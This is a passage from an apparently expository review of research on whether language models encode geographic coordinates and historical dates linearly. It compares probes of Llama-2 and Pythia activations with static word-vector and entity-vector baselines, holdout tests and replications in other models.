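| 1600–1814 | 97 |
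| 1815 onwards | 337 |

Leaving out more than two centuries in the middle hardly changed the probe's error, but leaving out either end raised it. Some of the error for the earliest block comes from its length, about two thousand years, but the latest block is about as long as the middle ones, so length doesn't explain its error. Barenholtz points out that the three middle blocks test only whether a probe can fill a gap between dates it has seen, while the outer two test whether it can go beyond them.

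Only two of the roughly thirty centuries in Gurnee and Tegmark's test were at an end of the range, so their average is a poor measure of the harder task. The artworks cover fewer decades and the headlines fewer years, so the ends count for more in those averages. Errors also rose more for those two lists, but three lists are too few to show that the ends are the reason.

The width of the blocks matters too. The smallest model's median error for death dates is about a century even on a random split, so leaving out one century creates a gap no wider than the probe's usual error. Block width can't fully explain the difference between time and space, because many countries are also small compared with the probe's errors in kilometres. Another likely cause is that leaving out Poland removes nearly all the Polish names from the training data, while leaving out a century removes nothing so distinctive.

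### When labels become coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could still explain their results if the features don't follow the borders of countries or decades. Features such as "Alpine", "French-speaking" and "on the Baltic" would help a probe locate a country missing from its training data, and a "Cold War" feature would help it date a song from a missing decade. A probe that used these features would pass a holdout test by country or decade for the same reason that it did with the Nordic feature.

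With enough overlapping labels, the distinction starts to break down. If one feature covers the Alps, another covers southern Germany and a third covers everything within reach of the Danube, knowing which of them apply narrows down a town's position. If the features also vary in strength, the position can be exact. Suppose a model has one feature for 1600 and another for 1700, and a person who died in 1640 activates the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.4. A probe with weights of 1600 and 1700 then predicts

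0.6 × 1600 + 0.4 × 1700 = 1640.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model's own format resembles this. They call it a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which the model represents each place or date as a combination of its nearest reference points, using both coarse and fine sets. If they are right, the model represents position, and the probe only supplies the degrees or years of the reference points. They suggest examining a model at different stages of training to see whether it first learns separate membership features and later arranges them into a map.

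There is some evidence that features can share a continuous quantity in this way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. For quantities such as the year, individual features responded only within a limited range, their strength varied smoothly, and neighbouring features overlapped. But the autoencoder itself may have split a continuous representation into pieces, so this doesn't show that the language model stores the quantity in pieces.

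A network can learn coordinates when its task requires them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in America. It had to predict which quadrant one city lay in relative to the other, as Seattle lies north-west of Denver. Each pair appeared only once, so the network couldn't learn the map from how often cities appeared together. A linear probe then predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions and kept the rest, it fell to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants.

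This is an example of strong evidence for coordinates, but that network's only task was to subtract one position from another. Ordinary text seldom requires such subtraction, and a model that predicts text may need only regions most of the time.

### Cities, landmarks, songs and books

A probe could also combine labels of a different kind. The model might have one direction for the latitude of cities and a separate one for the latitude of lakes and mountains, and the probe could add the two together. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out a whole type of entity, such as natural landmarks. The proximity errors for the largest model, averaged over types, were:

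| List | Ordinary split | Type left out |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States places | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 |

For places and people, the errors rose by less than a third or not at all, which is reasonable evidence that different types share much the same directions. Gurnee and Tegmark did not hold out types that made up most of a list, such as populated places in the world list and songs in the list of artworks. So the test shows that a probe fitted mainly on towns works fairly well on landmarks, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted on landmarks would work on towns. The decision not to hold out these types is also partly why the errors on the ordinary split differ from those in the block holdouts.

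The test can't show whether the shared directions are coordinates. A feature for "is in France" applies equally to Lyon and Mont Blanc, so a probe that added up country labels would also pass.

Gurnee and Tegmark name the artworks as the main exception. The error for artworks rose by 70%, and the increase was larger in the largest model than in the smallest. The error for headlines also rose, by about half. For the artworks, the rank correlation between true and predicted dates stayed high, which suggests that the probe put the works of the missing type in roughly the right order but shifted them all earlier or all later.

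They attribute the shift to the uneven spread of songs, films and books over the seventy years. If the songs on the list are more recent on average than the films, a probe can reduce its error by predicting later dates for songs. That shortcut works as long as the mix of types stays the same, but a probe trained without books can't reliably adjust its predictions for them.

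## How much of this is already in plain word statistics?

A newspaper probably mentions Memphis with Nashville more often than with Seattle. If so, a record of which words occur together contains some geography, and a language model that had learned little more than that record might still contain the region and period labels that a probe uses. Researchers had extracted rough maps from such records long before 2023. In 2026, Barenholtz reran two of Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on word statistics alone.

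### Maps from newspapers and novels

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the hypothesis that "cities that are located together are debated together". They studied 50 large American cities by applying latent semantic analysis to samples from three mid-1990s newspapers, each 3 to 5 million words long. The method starts from a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph, which for the *New York Times* covered 53,263 words and 35,299 paragraphs. It then compresses each word's row to 300 numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Even if Memphis and Nashville never share a paragraph in a sample this small, their lists can be similar if both cities appear with the same other words.

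The researchers measured the similarity of two cities' lists, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

They fed the cosines for all pairs into multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Although this procedure used no coordinates, one axis of the plane correlated with longitude, at between 0.29 and 0.61 depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude, at between 0.32 and 0.44. These correlations explain 8% to 37% of the variance, so the maps were crude. Twenty-eight students from Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, and the averages of their marks correlated with the true positions at 0.81 and 0.83.

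Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so the method might have grouped Memphis with Nashville just because "TN" followed both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the test on a trillion words from varied sources, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other. The correlations were 0.36 for longitude and 0.32 for latitude, about as high as in the newspaper test, but they required a collection some 250,000 times larger.

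Word statistics can also encode the geography of fictional places. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. They also asked people to estimate the cities' locations after either reading Tolkien's texts or memorising a map. The two groups gave very similar estimates, but the word statistics predicted the readers' estimates better than the map group's.

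Indirect associations may not be enough, however. In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, Avery, Goldstone and Jones experimentally controlled which words occurred together and concluded that traditional models of this kind reproduce a map only if the place names themselves co-occur. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proposes that co-occurrence counts contain a map because co-occurrence depends mainly on distance in space or time.

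These early maps also had no orientation. Louwerse and Zwaan acknowledged that multidimensional scaling doesn't distinguish north from south, and *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes that the linguistic data didn't provide absolute locations. To get coordinates in degrees, researchers had to fit a formula to places with known coordinates, as Gurnee and Tegmark later did with Llama-2.

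### From word vectors to coordinates

By the mid-2010s, researchers usually recorded word statistics as static word vectors, which represent each word with a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. Word2Vec, a widely used method, learns these vectors by adjusting each word's vector to predict the words that occur near it. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used Word2Vec vectors to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from an online database. They trained a separate regression for each fact and tested it on countries and cities left out of training.

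For countries, the vectors predicted latitude and longitude better than any other numerical facts. They also predicted telephone calling codes well, since these follow geography (codes in the 20s and 200s belong mostly to Africa). Their predictions of ISO numeric country codes, which are assigned in roughly alphabetical order, were worse than always guessing the mean. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that texts about a country reflect its region and wealth, but seldom anything connected with its ISO number.

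Distances calculated from the predicted coordinates correlated with the true distances at 0.88 for cities but only 0.49 for countries. One likely reason is that a test city usually had other cities from its own country in the training data, whereas a test country had only its neighbours. The errors also suggest that the regression relied on the kind of place being located. For example, it put the Pacific islands of Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near Seychelles and Mauritius.

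Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, fitted a linear map from word vectors to points on a globe, using 124 cities for training and 316 for testing. Latent semantic analysis, by then an old method, did best, with a mean error of 1,437 km. The largest set of GloVe vectors, which are trained on co-occurrence counts across a whole corpus, had a mean error of 2,044 km, compared with about 10,000 km for random placement. How often a city's name occurred in Wikipedia made no clear difference. The worst errors came mainly from cities that share a name with someone or something more famous, such as Kobe (the basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the German chancellor). A static vector combines every use of a word, so the vectors for these cities largely reflect their more famous namesakes.

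A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can use context to tell such meanings apart, but the first comparison showed no clear benefit. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, put the names of 3,527 cities into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and probed the activations of five small transformers. With a linear probe, Word2Vec had a mean error of 3,447 km. Only the larger version of BERT did better, at 3,077 km, and GPT-2 did worst, at 4,498 km. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec beat all five, at 2,612 km. Larger versions of the same model did consistently better than smaller ones, which Liétard and colleagues took as a sign that geographical knowledge can be learned from more complex patterns of co-occurrence.

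### The 2023 probes without a language model

Llama-2 is far larger than any of those transformers. Barenholtz says that Gurnee and Tegmark cited the comparison with Word2Vec but criticised it as limited to small models and a few hundred cities, although it covered more than three thousand. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own six lists. Barenholtz tested them on two of those lists, world places and historical figures. An earlier version of Barenholtz's paper also used 272 cities, which the current version drops.

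Barenholtz tested three sets of static word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, each with 300 numbers per word. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name, ignoring word order, then fitted a ridge regression on the original training names and scored it on the original test names. The test excluded the 8% to 15% of places and 2% to 3% of people whose names contained no word with a vector.

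Averaged word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText. For year of death, the scores were 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57. Even the smallest Llama-2 model did much better in the original study, reaching 0.88 and 0.79. The averaged vectors also scored lower than Garg's spelling baseline, which reached 0.61 and 0.60 on the same two lists, although the comparison is rough because Garg scored every name. These averages alone are therefore weak evidence that co-occurrence matters, since much of what they predict can also be predicted from spelling.

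Barenholtz then extracted activations from the smallest Llama-2 to compare every representation on the same test names. The table gives R² for names that have a GloVe vector. Layer 0 is the token's starting vector, before attention adds information from the rest of the name.

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
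| Word2Vec, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2 7B, last token at layer 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2 7B, all tokens at layer 0, averaged | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 24, reduced to 300 numbers | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2 7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes began after the first layer, so their results didn't show how much was available before any processing. The starting vector of the last token alone predicts coordinates about as well as the word vectors do, even though that token is often just the end of a name. Averaging the starting vectors of all the tokens helps a lot with year of death, but the scores for both coordinates and year of death remain far below those at layer 24. The layers therefore add something beyond bringing all the pieces of the name together.

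The length of the activations does not explain the gap either. A Llama-2 activation has 4,096 entries and a word vector has 300, and giving a probe more inputs tends to raise R². Barenholtz therefore used principal component analysis to reduce the activations to 300 numbers, and the scores fell by only 0.01 or 0.02. The same reduction lowered the scores of Pythia, the other model family in the original study, by at most 0.03. Before the reduction, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had scored 0.76, 0.79 and 0.70.

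### How a word can stand in for a longitude

To find words that a probe could be using, Barenholtz also measured how similar each of 15,923 common words' GloVe vectors was to each place's averaged vector, then correlated that similarity with the place's latitude and longitude. Places farther east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and places farther west had vectors closer to "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities. Places farther south had vectors closer to words such as "mozambican" and "dengue". The strongest correlations reached 0.45.

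Some words would correlate fairly well with longitude by chance because there are so many to choose from, so any single example is weak evidence. But the examples show how a weighted sum could estimate longitude from words that don't state a location. British spelling, for instance, is common in texts about Britain, India and Australia, all of which lie east of the Americas.

Country names matter somewhat more than most words for predicting a place's coordinates. For each category of words, Barenholtz deleted up to 20 associated directions from the GloVe vectors and refitted the probe. Deleting the directions for 68 country words lowered R² by 0.095 for latitude and 0.091 for longitude, compared with 0.032 and 0.055 for random words matched in frequency and other respects. Deleting the directions for words such as "north" and "south" had no more effect than deleting those for random words.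 Most of the information survived every deletion, so it must be spread across many kinds of words.

### Sorting into groups and ordering within them

Because country labels alone can give a high R², Barenholtz also measured how well each probe orders places within a country and people within a century. The method subtracts the group's mean from each true value and each prediction, then correlates the results. Suppose one country has places at latitudes 60, 62 and 64, another has places at 38, 40 and 42, and a probe predicts 61, 62, 63 and 41, 40, 39. R² is 0.97, but the within-country correlation is 0 because the probe orders the first country's places correctly and the second's in reverse.

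By this measure, every representation did poorly:

| Representation | Within country, latitude | Within country, longitude | Within century, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Llama-2 orders places within a country clearly better than the word vectors do, but its correlation of 0.35 accounts for only 12% of the variance. Within continents, its correlation for latitude is much higher, at 0.80 compared with GloVe's 0.33. But knowing only each place's country would give 0.92, so reaching 0.80 doesn't require anything finer than country labels. Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2 outperforms word vectors mostly by assigning places to the right country and people to the right century, both of which richer word associations should also improve.

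In support of this, Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which discards all the probe's distinctions within countries. Llama-2's R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging also corrects large errors. If a probe put one Spanish town in Mexico, using the average for Spain would move it back near Spain.

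Large mistakes also distort the within-country correlation. Suppose a country has five towns at latitudes 50 to 54, one degree apart, and a probe places all of them perfectly except the middle one, which it puts at latitude 10. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.08. Some of the apparently poor ordering within countries may therefore come from occasionally placing towns in the wrong country.

One of Barenholtz's tests suggests that Llama-2's activations contain more geographic order within countries than the original probe shows. Removing everything that country labels could predict had reduced R² to almost nothing. But a new probe fitted on what remained reached within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. When Barenholtz also removed whatever averaged word vectors could predict of the remainder, the correlations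 fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. For historical figures, the correlation was 0.13 after the first step and 0.03 after the second.

So the claim that every representation orders items poorly holds for people within a century, but for places it describes the original probe better than the activations. A correlation of 0.55 is still modest. It may also depend heavily on large countries, where places can be thousands of kilometres apart, and labels for which American state a place is in could produce some of it without any coordinates.

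Barenholtz also measured how much of the probe's success depends on information that the activations share with word vectors. A weighted sum of word vectors could reproduce a third or less of the variation in Llama-2's activations, but deleting that part lowered R² for coordinates from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Deleting random directions that held as much of the variation made almost no difference, so the overlap is concentrated in the part of the activations that the probe uses. However, Barenholtz points out that both representations contain country labels, so the result can't show that they share anything finer than country.

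### One vector for each entity

An averaged word vector represents a place called Springfield poorly, because the word "Springfield" has the same vector whether it refers to the city in Illinois, Massachusetts or Missouri. Barenholtz avoided this problem by using Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each article in English Wikipedia its own vector. Training adjusts that vector to predict both the words around links to the article and the other articles connected to it by links. The resulting entity vector is static, like a word vector, but represents one specific person or place.

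Entity vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the people. Barenholtz trained and tested every representation only on these items. Paired figures in the table are for latitude and longitude, and the correlations are within countries or centuries.

| Representation | Places: R² | Places: correlation | Places: median error (km) | People: R² | People: correlation | People: median error (years) |
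|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
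| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows are directly comparable because their vectors come from the same text and training. Using the entity's vector instead of vectors for the words in its name closes 64% of the gap to Llama-2 for latitude, 54% for longitude and 88% for year of death. Measured by R², entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates (difference 0.00, 95% interval −0.09 to 0.05) and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 on year of death (difference 0.01, −0.04 to 0.05).

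This is the strongest result in the paper. An R² of 0.80 is too high to be the effect of a few suggestive letters, and the vectors reach it without processing the name. A transformer can therefore score as highly as Llama-2 did on historical figures without having learned more about their dates than a list of associations would contain.

Pythia matches the entity vectors on coordinates only in R². Its median error is 1,192 km, less than half their 2,448 km. The two can have similar R² because R² depends on squared errors. If a probe misses ten places by 10 degrees each, the squared errors sum to 1,000. One that gets nine exactly right and misses the tenth by about 32 degrees has roughly the same sum, but a median error of 0. Pythia seems to place most things fairly well and a few very badly, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about nearly everything. Llama-2 is better than the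 entity vectors on both measures, with an R² about 0.11 higher and a median error of 758 km, less than a third as large.

The comparison is uneven, and Barenholtz doesn't present it otherwise. Entity vectors start with the identity of each person or place, whereas a transformer has to infer it from the name. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists of places, and a town's article presumably links to the articles on its province and country. But each vector has only 300 numbers, and Llama-2 trained on far more text than Wikipedia contains. Barenholtz calls the result an existence proof. Given the right referent, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance. This doesn't show that Llama-2 stores its information in the same way.

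The items with an entity vector are also easier than the rest. Llama-2's R² for year of death is 0.82 for people who have one and 0.68 for people who don't, and R² drops by similar amounts for the other representations. The comparison is still fair for the items it covers, but it leaves out more than a third of the historical figures.

### Continents and periods left out

Barenholtz also ran the continent and period holdouts on Pythia and the static vectors. The results differ from those on the random split, at least for dates. The table gives R² over all held-out predictions. The figures for entity vectors cover fewer items than the others.

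| Representation | Continents left out: latitude | Continents left out: longitude | Periods left out: year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2 7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

Every representation scored below zero on missing continents, so this test gives no evidence that the transformers have a map that the static vectors lack.

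When whole periods were left out of the data used to fit the probe, only the two transformers scored above zero on those periods. Entity vectors, which had matched Llama-2 on the random split, did worst. Llama-2's median error was also smaller than GloVe's for every period, by 61 years for the latest deaths and 135 years for the earliest. A probe fitted on some periods therefore predicts dates in others better from a transformer's activations than from static vectors, as one would expect if the transformer encoded dates more consistently across history. However, an R² of 0.19 is low, and some of the advantage may come from the transformers' full-length activations, which have more dimensions than the static vectors.

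### What a probe score can no longer show

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the world, and took their probe results as evidence for the latter. The static vectors undermine that inference, because they are statistics about words and a probe can also predict unseen places and people from them. Only the transformer's advantage over these vectors needs explaining. For places, that advantage includes much smaller typical errors and better ordering within countries. For historical figures, it is narrower and consists mainly of somewhat smaller errors and better performance on missing periods.

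Llama-2's advantage over the static vectors could come from differences in training text, architecture or use of context, which Barenholtz didn't separate. A static vector also understates how much information word associations could provide, because it has to combine all the uses of a word. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Llama-2 holds better associations or something closer to a coordinate.

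The largest model in the comparison was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The 70-billion-parameter version scored higher in the original study and might do better within countries or on missing periods. Barenholtz also didn't test the lists for the United States, New York, artworks or headlines. Artworks would be the most informative of these, because spelling predicts their dates so poorly. A vector for each song, film or book might come close to Llama-2's score, as entity vectors did for historical figures, but the existing results don't show whether it would. Static vectors also can't show whether a language model uses any of this information when it generates text, because they don't generate text themselves.

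## Do other models and languages show it, and where is it weak?

Most of the evidence so far comes from two families of models, Llama-2 and Pythia, and from names written in English. Garg refitted one of the New York probes and Barenholtz reran the smallest Llama-2 on places and historical figures, but both used models and lists from the original study. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) also used the smallest Llama-2, fitting a curved probe with 29,503 of the artworks and 17,381 of the American places. These studies confirm or extend the original measurements but don't show whether other models give the same result. Researchers have also studied other models, but most changed the data or the method at the same time.

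### The same places in other models

The closest replication is *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot. They took 39,504 names from the world list, split them as in the original study, and fitted the same kind of ridge probe to eleven families of models, nine of them new.

They put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and read the activation at the last token of X. Six of the families, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, process text from left to right, so only "Where is" and the name itself can affect that activation. The other five are encoders such as BERT, which process the whole sentence at once.

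R² rose with model size in both kinds of model, and even very small models produced a recognisable map of the world. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times as large, which Godey and colleagues had not expected. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and books, and the list of places comes from Wikipedia, so its training text may have suited the test unusually well.

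Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more weights. To check whether this explained the trend, Godey and colleagues joined each activation to a copy of itself and refitted the probe. The scores fell slightly, and they concluded that length alone was not responsible. However, a copy adds no new directions. Ridge regression would split each weight w evenly between an entry and its copy, and the penalty on the two halves would be

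λ(w/2)² + λ(w/2)² = λw²/2.

Doubling the activation is the same as fitting the original probe with half the penalty. Barenholtz's test is better evidence on this point, because cutting the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia to 300 numbers barely lowered the scores.

Two multilingual models did worse than their counterparts, although they were presumably trained on text covering more of the world. XLM-R scored below other encoders, and mGPT scored slightly below Pythia models of the same size. The prompt was in English and the names came from English Wikipedia, so anything a model had learned about Thailand from Thai text may not have helped much.

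*More than Correlation* shares only its basic idea with the original study. It found signs of spatial structure in DeBERTa and GPT-Neo using linear and nonlinear probes and representational similarity analysis, which checks whether places close together on the map also have similar activations.

### Newer open models

Nobody appears to have published a plain rerun of the 2023 probes on Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma or OLMo, and the nearest studies trained models on geographic text first. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* trained models such as Llama-3.2-1B on descriptions of places, then probed them for coordinates. A nonlinear probe recovered the coordinates more accurately than a linear one. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on pairs of locations and descriptions from Los Angeles and London, then tested them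 on parts of those cities left out of training. Both studies show what a model can learn from geographic training, which may differ from what it learns by predicting ordinary text.

Written answers can't replace such probes, but their accuracy in *GPSBench* declined similarly at finer scales. All 14 models identified the country more often than the province, and the province more often than the city.

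Researchers could also probe models partway through training, as Gurnee and Tegmark suggested. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, are available for OLMo-2 and Pythia. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used them to measure how activations spread across directions and found three phases during pretraining. Its measures describe the activations as a whole, so they can't show whether any direction follows latitude. Fitting the old probes to these checkpoints would be fairly easy, but apparently no one has published such a study.

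### Do neighbouring towns have similar activations?

De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, tested whether nearby places produce similar activations in Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. They did not fit a probe for coordinates. They used 6,294 places in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in New York and three neighbouring states. For each place, they averaged the activations over all the tokens of the prompt at each of three layers, then tested each of the 4,096 entries in the averaged activations separately.

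Their measure was Moran's I, a standard statistic in geography. For n places where an activation entry has the values x₁, x₂ and so on, with mean x̄, it is

I = (n / S) × Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

In the simplest version, the weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if places i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of all the weights. Suppose four towns lie in a row. If an entry has the values 2, 2, 0 and 0 for those towns, I is 0.33, because most neighbours are alike. If the values are 2, 0, 2 and 0, I is −1.

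Across the three layers, 1,841 of 12,288 entries (about 15%) had a statistically significant I of at least 0.3. The prompts make this figure hard to interpret. De Sabbata and colleagues added the state, the Italian province or the country within the United Kingdom to place names, as in "Liverpool, England", because many names are ambiguous. An entry that responds to the words "Northern Ireland" will have similar values for every town there, even if the model has no information about the towns.

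They expected this, so they also looked for patterns that didn't match the regions in the prompts. One entry rose gradually from the north of Italy to the south, although the prompts gave only the town and the province. This is better evidence that the model encodes geography, but the province's location alone could have produced the pattern. Another entry was high in East Anglia and the East Midlands and low in London, Manchester, New York and Philadelphia, so it may have responded partly to how urban a place was.

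Many entries responded to several unrelated regions, so De Sabbata and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to separate the middle layer's activations into 32,768 features. One feature responded to Wales, which the prompts named, and another to all of southern Italy, even though no prompt named that region. A third responded to both north-east Italy and north-west England, for no obvious reason.

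Only 67 of the features, or 0.2%, met the same threshold for Moran's I. De Sabbata and colleagues suggest that the model represents geographical information sparsely and diffusely. But 99.53% of the features were zero for every place, and the 67 make up more than two fifths of the remaining 154 or so. Even that share doesn't show that geography is prominent in the model, because the autoencoder was trained only on place names.

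The southern Italy feature is a broad regional label of the kind that could help a probe locate a province missing from its training data. The study gives some evidence, from one model and three parts of the world, of features that mark membership in regions of different sizes. It gives much less evidence that the model represents coordinates.

### Ranking places with a few examples

In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used commercial embedding models whose internal activations outsiders can't see. An embedding model takes a whole text and returns one list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI offer such models through online interfaces.

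Instead of fitting a probe, Feuerstein and colleagues chose a few pairs of examples from opposite ends of a scale, which they call seeds. Suppose p is the embedding of a place in the far north, such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, and q is the embedding of one in the far south, such as Cape Horn. Subtracting q from p cancels much of what the two have in common, such as being remote. The sum over several pairs is the axis:

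d = (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + …

The score of any other place is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the axis. A place scores high if its embedding is more like the northern seeds than the southern ones, and sorting places by score ranks them from north to south. The same procedure with eastern and western seeds ranks them by longitude.

In one of Google's models, using two pairs of seeds for each axis, the scores of well-known places correlated with their true latitude at 0.80 and with their true longitude at 0.94. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of places in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude. About 81% of pairs were therefore in the right order from north to south, and about 90% from east to west.

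A clear advantage over ridge regression is that four seeds fix the whole axis, so there aren't thousands of weights that could memorise the places. But a model that encoded only broad regional labels, not coordinates, could still produce a correlation of 0.94, just as it could produce a high R².

A correlation also doesn't account for scale. To draw a map, Feuerstein and colleagues had to stretch the scores to fit the true range of latitudes and longitudes. Stonehenge and Machu Picchu then landed near their real positions, but the Statue of Liberty was far off. They suggest this might be because it has many replicas, or because the common words "statue" and "liberty" pull the embedding towards something more general. Embedding a place's full Wikipedia article instead of its name improved accuracy, though the article may state the location. They also saw hints that the embeddings represent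 longitude as a circle.

To test time, they ranked State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 by date. With three pairs of seeds, τ was 0.79 for one of Voyage AI's models and 0.59 for OpenAI's. The addresses contain many clues to their dates, such as names, wars and sometimes the year itself, so ranking them is easier than recalling when a person died. They could still rank the addresses after masking years, events and people's names, but they call that result preliminary.

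Another test used newspaper articles on world news from May 2020 to October 2025, averaging the embeddings of each day's titles and subtitles. When the seeds came from the beginning and end of the period, the scores ordered the days in between well. Days before the first seeds or after the last did not continue along the axis, and seeds close to the target dates ranked days more accurately than distant ones.

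Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis follows changes in the news rather than an abstract scale of time. A line from pandemic stories to the stories of 2025 can order the years between them, but it is little help in ordering 2012 and 2015. Barenholtz's probes for year of death failed in a similar way. They worked when the missing periods were in the middle of the range but did badly at the ends. The two studies used different models, texts and methods, so their agreement is some evidence that the weakness isn't specific to one setup.

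### A written year is a different input

Other studies of time in newer models use years that appear in the text, such as "1994". This differs from asking a model to process "Blanche of Castile" and checking whether her date of death is present in the activation. With a written year, the answer is already in the input. Suppose an activation records each of the four digits along its own direction. A weighted sum then recovers the year exactly:

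1000 × 1 + 100 × 9 + 10 × 9 + 1 × 4 = 1994.

R² would be 1 even if the model didn't represent 1999 and 2000 as neighbours, so a linear layout of written years doesn't replicate the finding about historical figures.

*The Other Mind* (2025) shows that the way a year is spelled can affect how models represent it. The study asked Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to judge how similar two years were, and used linear probes to predict several kinds of distance between them. In the smallest Llama models, the probes did best on a logarithmic distance. In some of the largest models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the later layers also encoded Levenshtein distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one year into the other. For example, 1999 is four changes from 2000 but only one from 1899.

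Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared activations for the years 1990 to 2024 in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language. They wrote each date in three formats, which in English look like "2023-07-03", "03/07/2023" and "03 July 2023". They averaged the activations for each year, plotted the path from one year to the next, and used the R² of a linear probe to measure how straight the years' arrangement was.

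In a Qwen 3 model, the paths traced by years in different languages were tangled at the input. The English, German and Chinese paths had begun to straighten by the middle layers and were nearly straight at layer 21, where the Hausa years still formed a curved cluster. One possible cause is the amount of training text, since the web corpus that Bhatia and colleagues used for comparison holds 300 gigabytes of English and 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa. Tokenization may also contribute. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps "October" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into three pieces.

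Bhatia and colleagues also report how strongly the straightness of a model's layout of years correlates with its accuracy on tasks such as adding years to a date or converting between time zones. The correlation is 0.77 for English, 0.75 for Chinese, 0.44 for German, 0.34 for Arabic and 0.10 for Hausa. In English and Chinese, models with a straighter layout usually answer more questions correctly. These figures don't measure how straight the layout is in each language.

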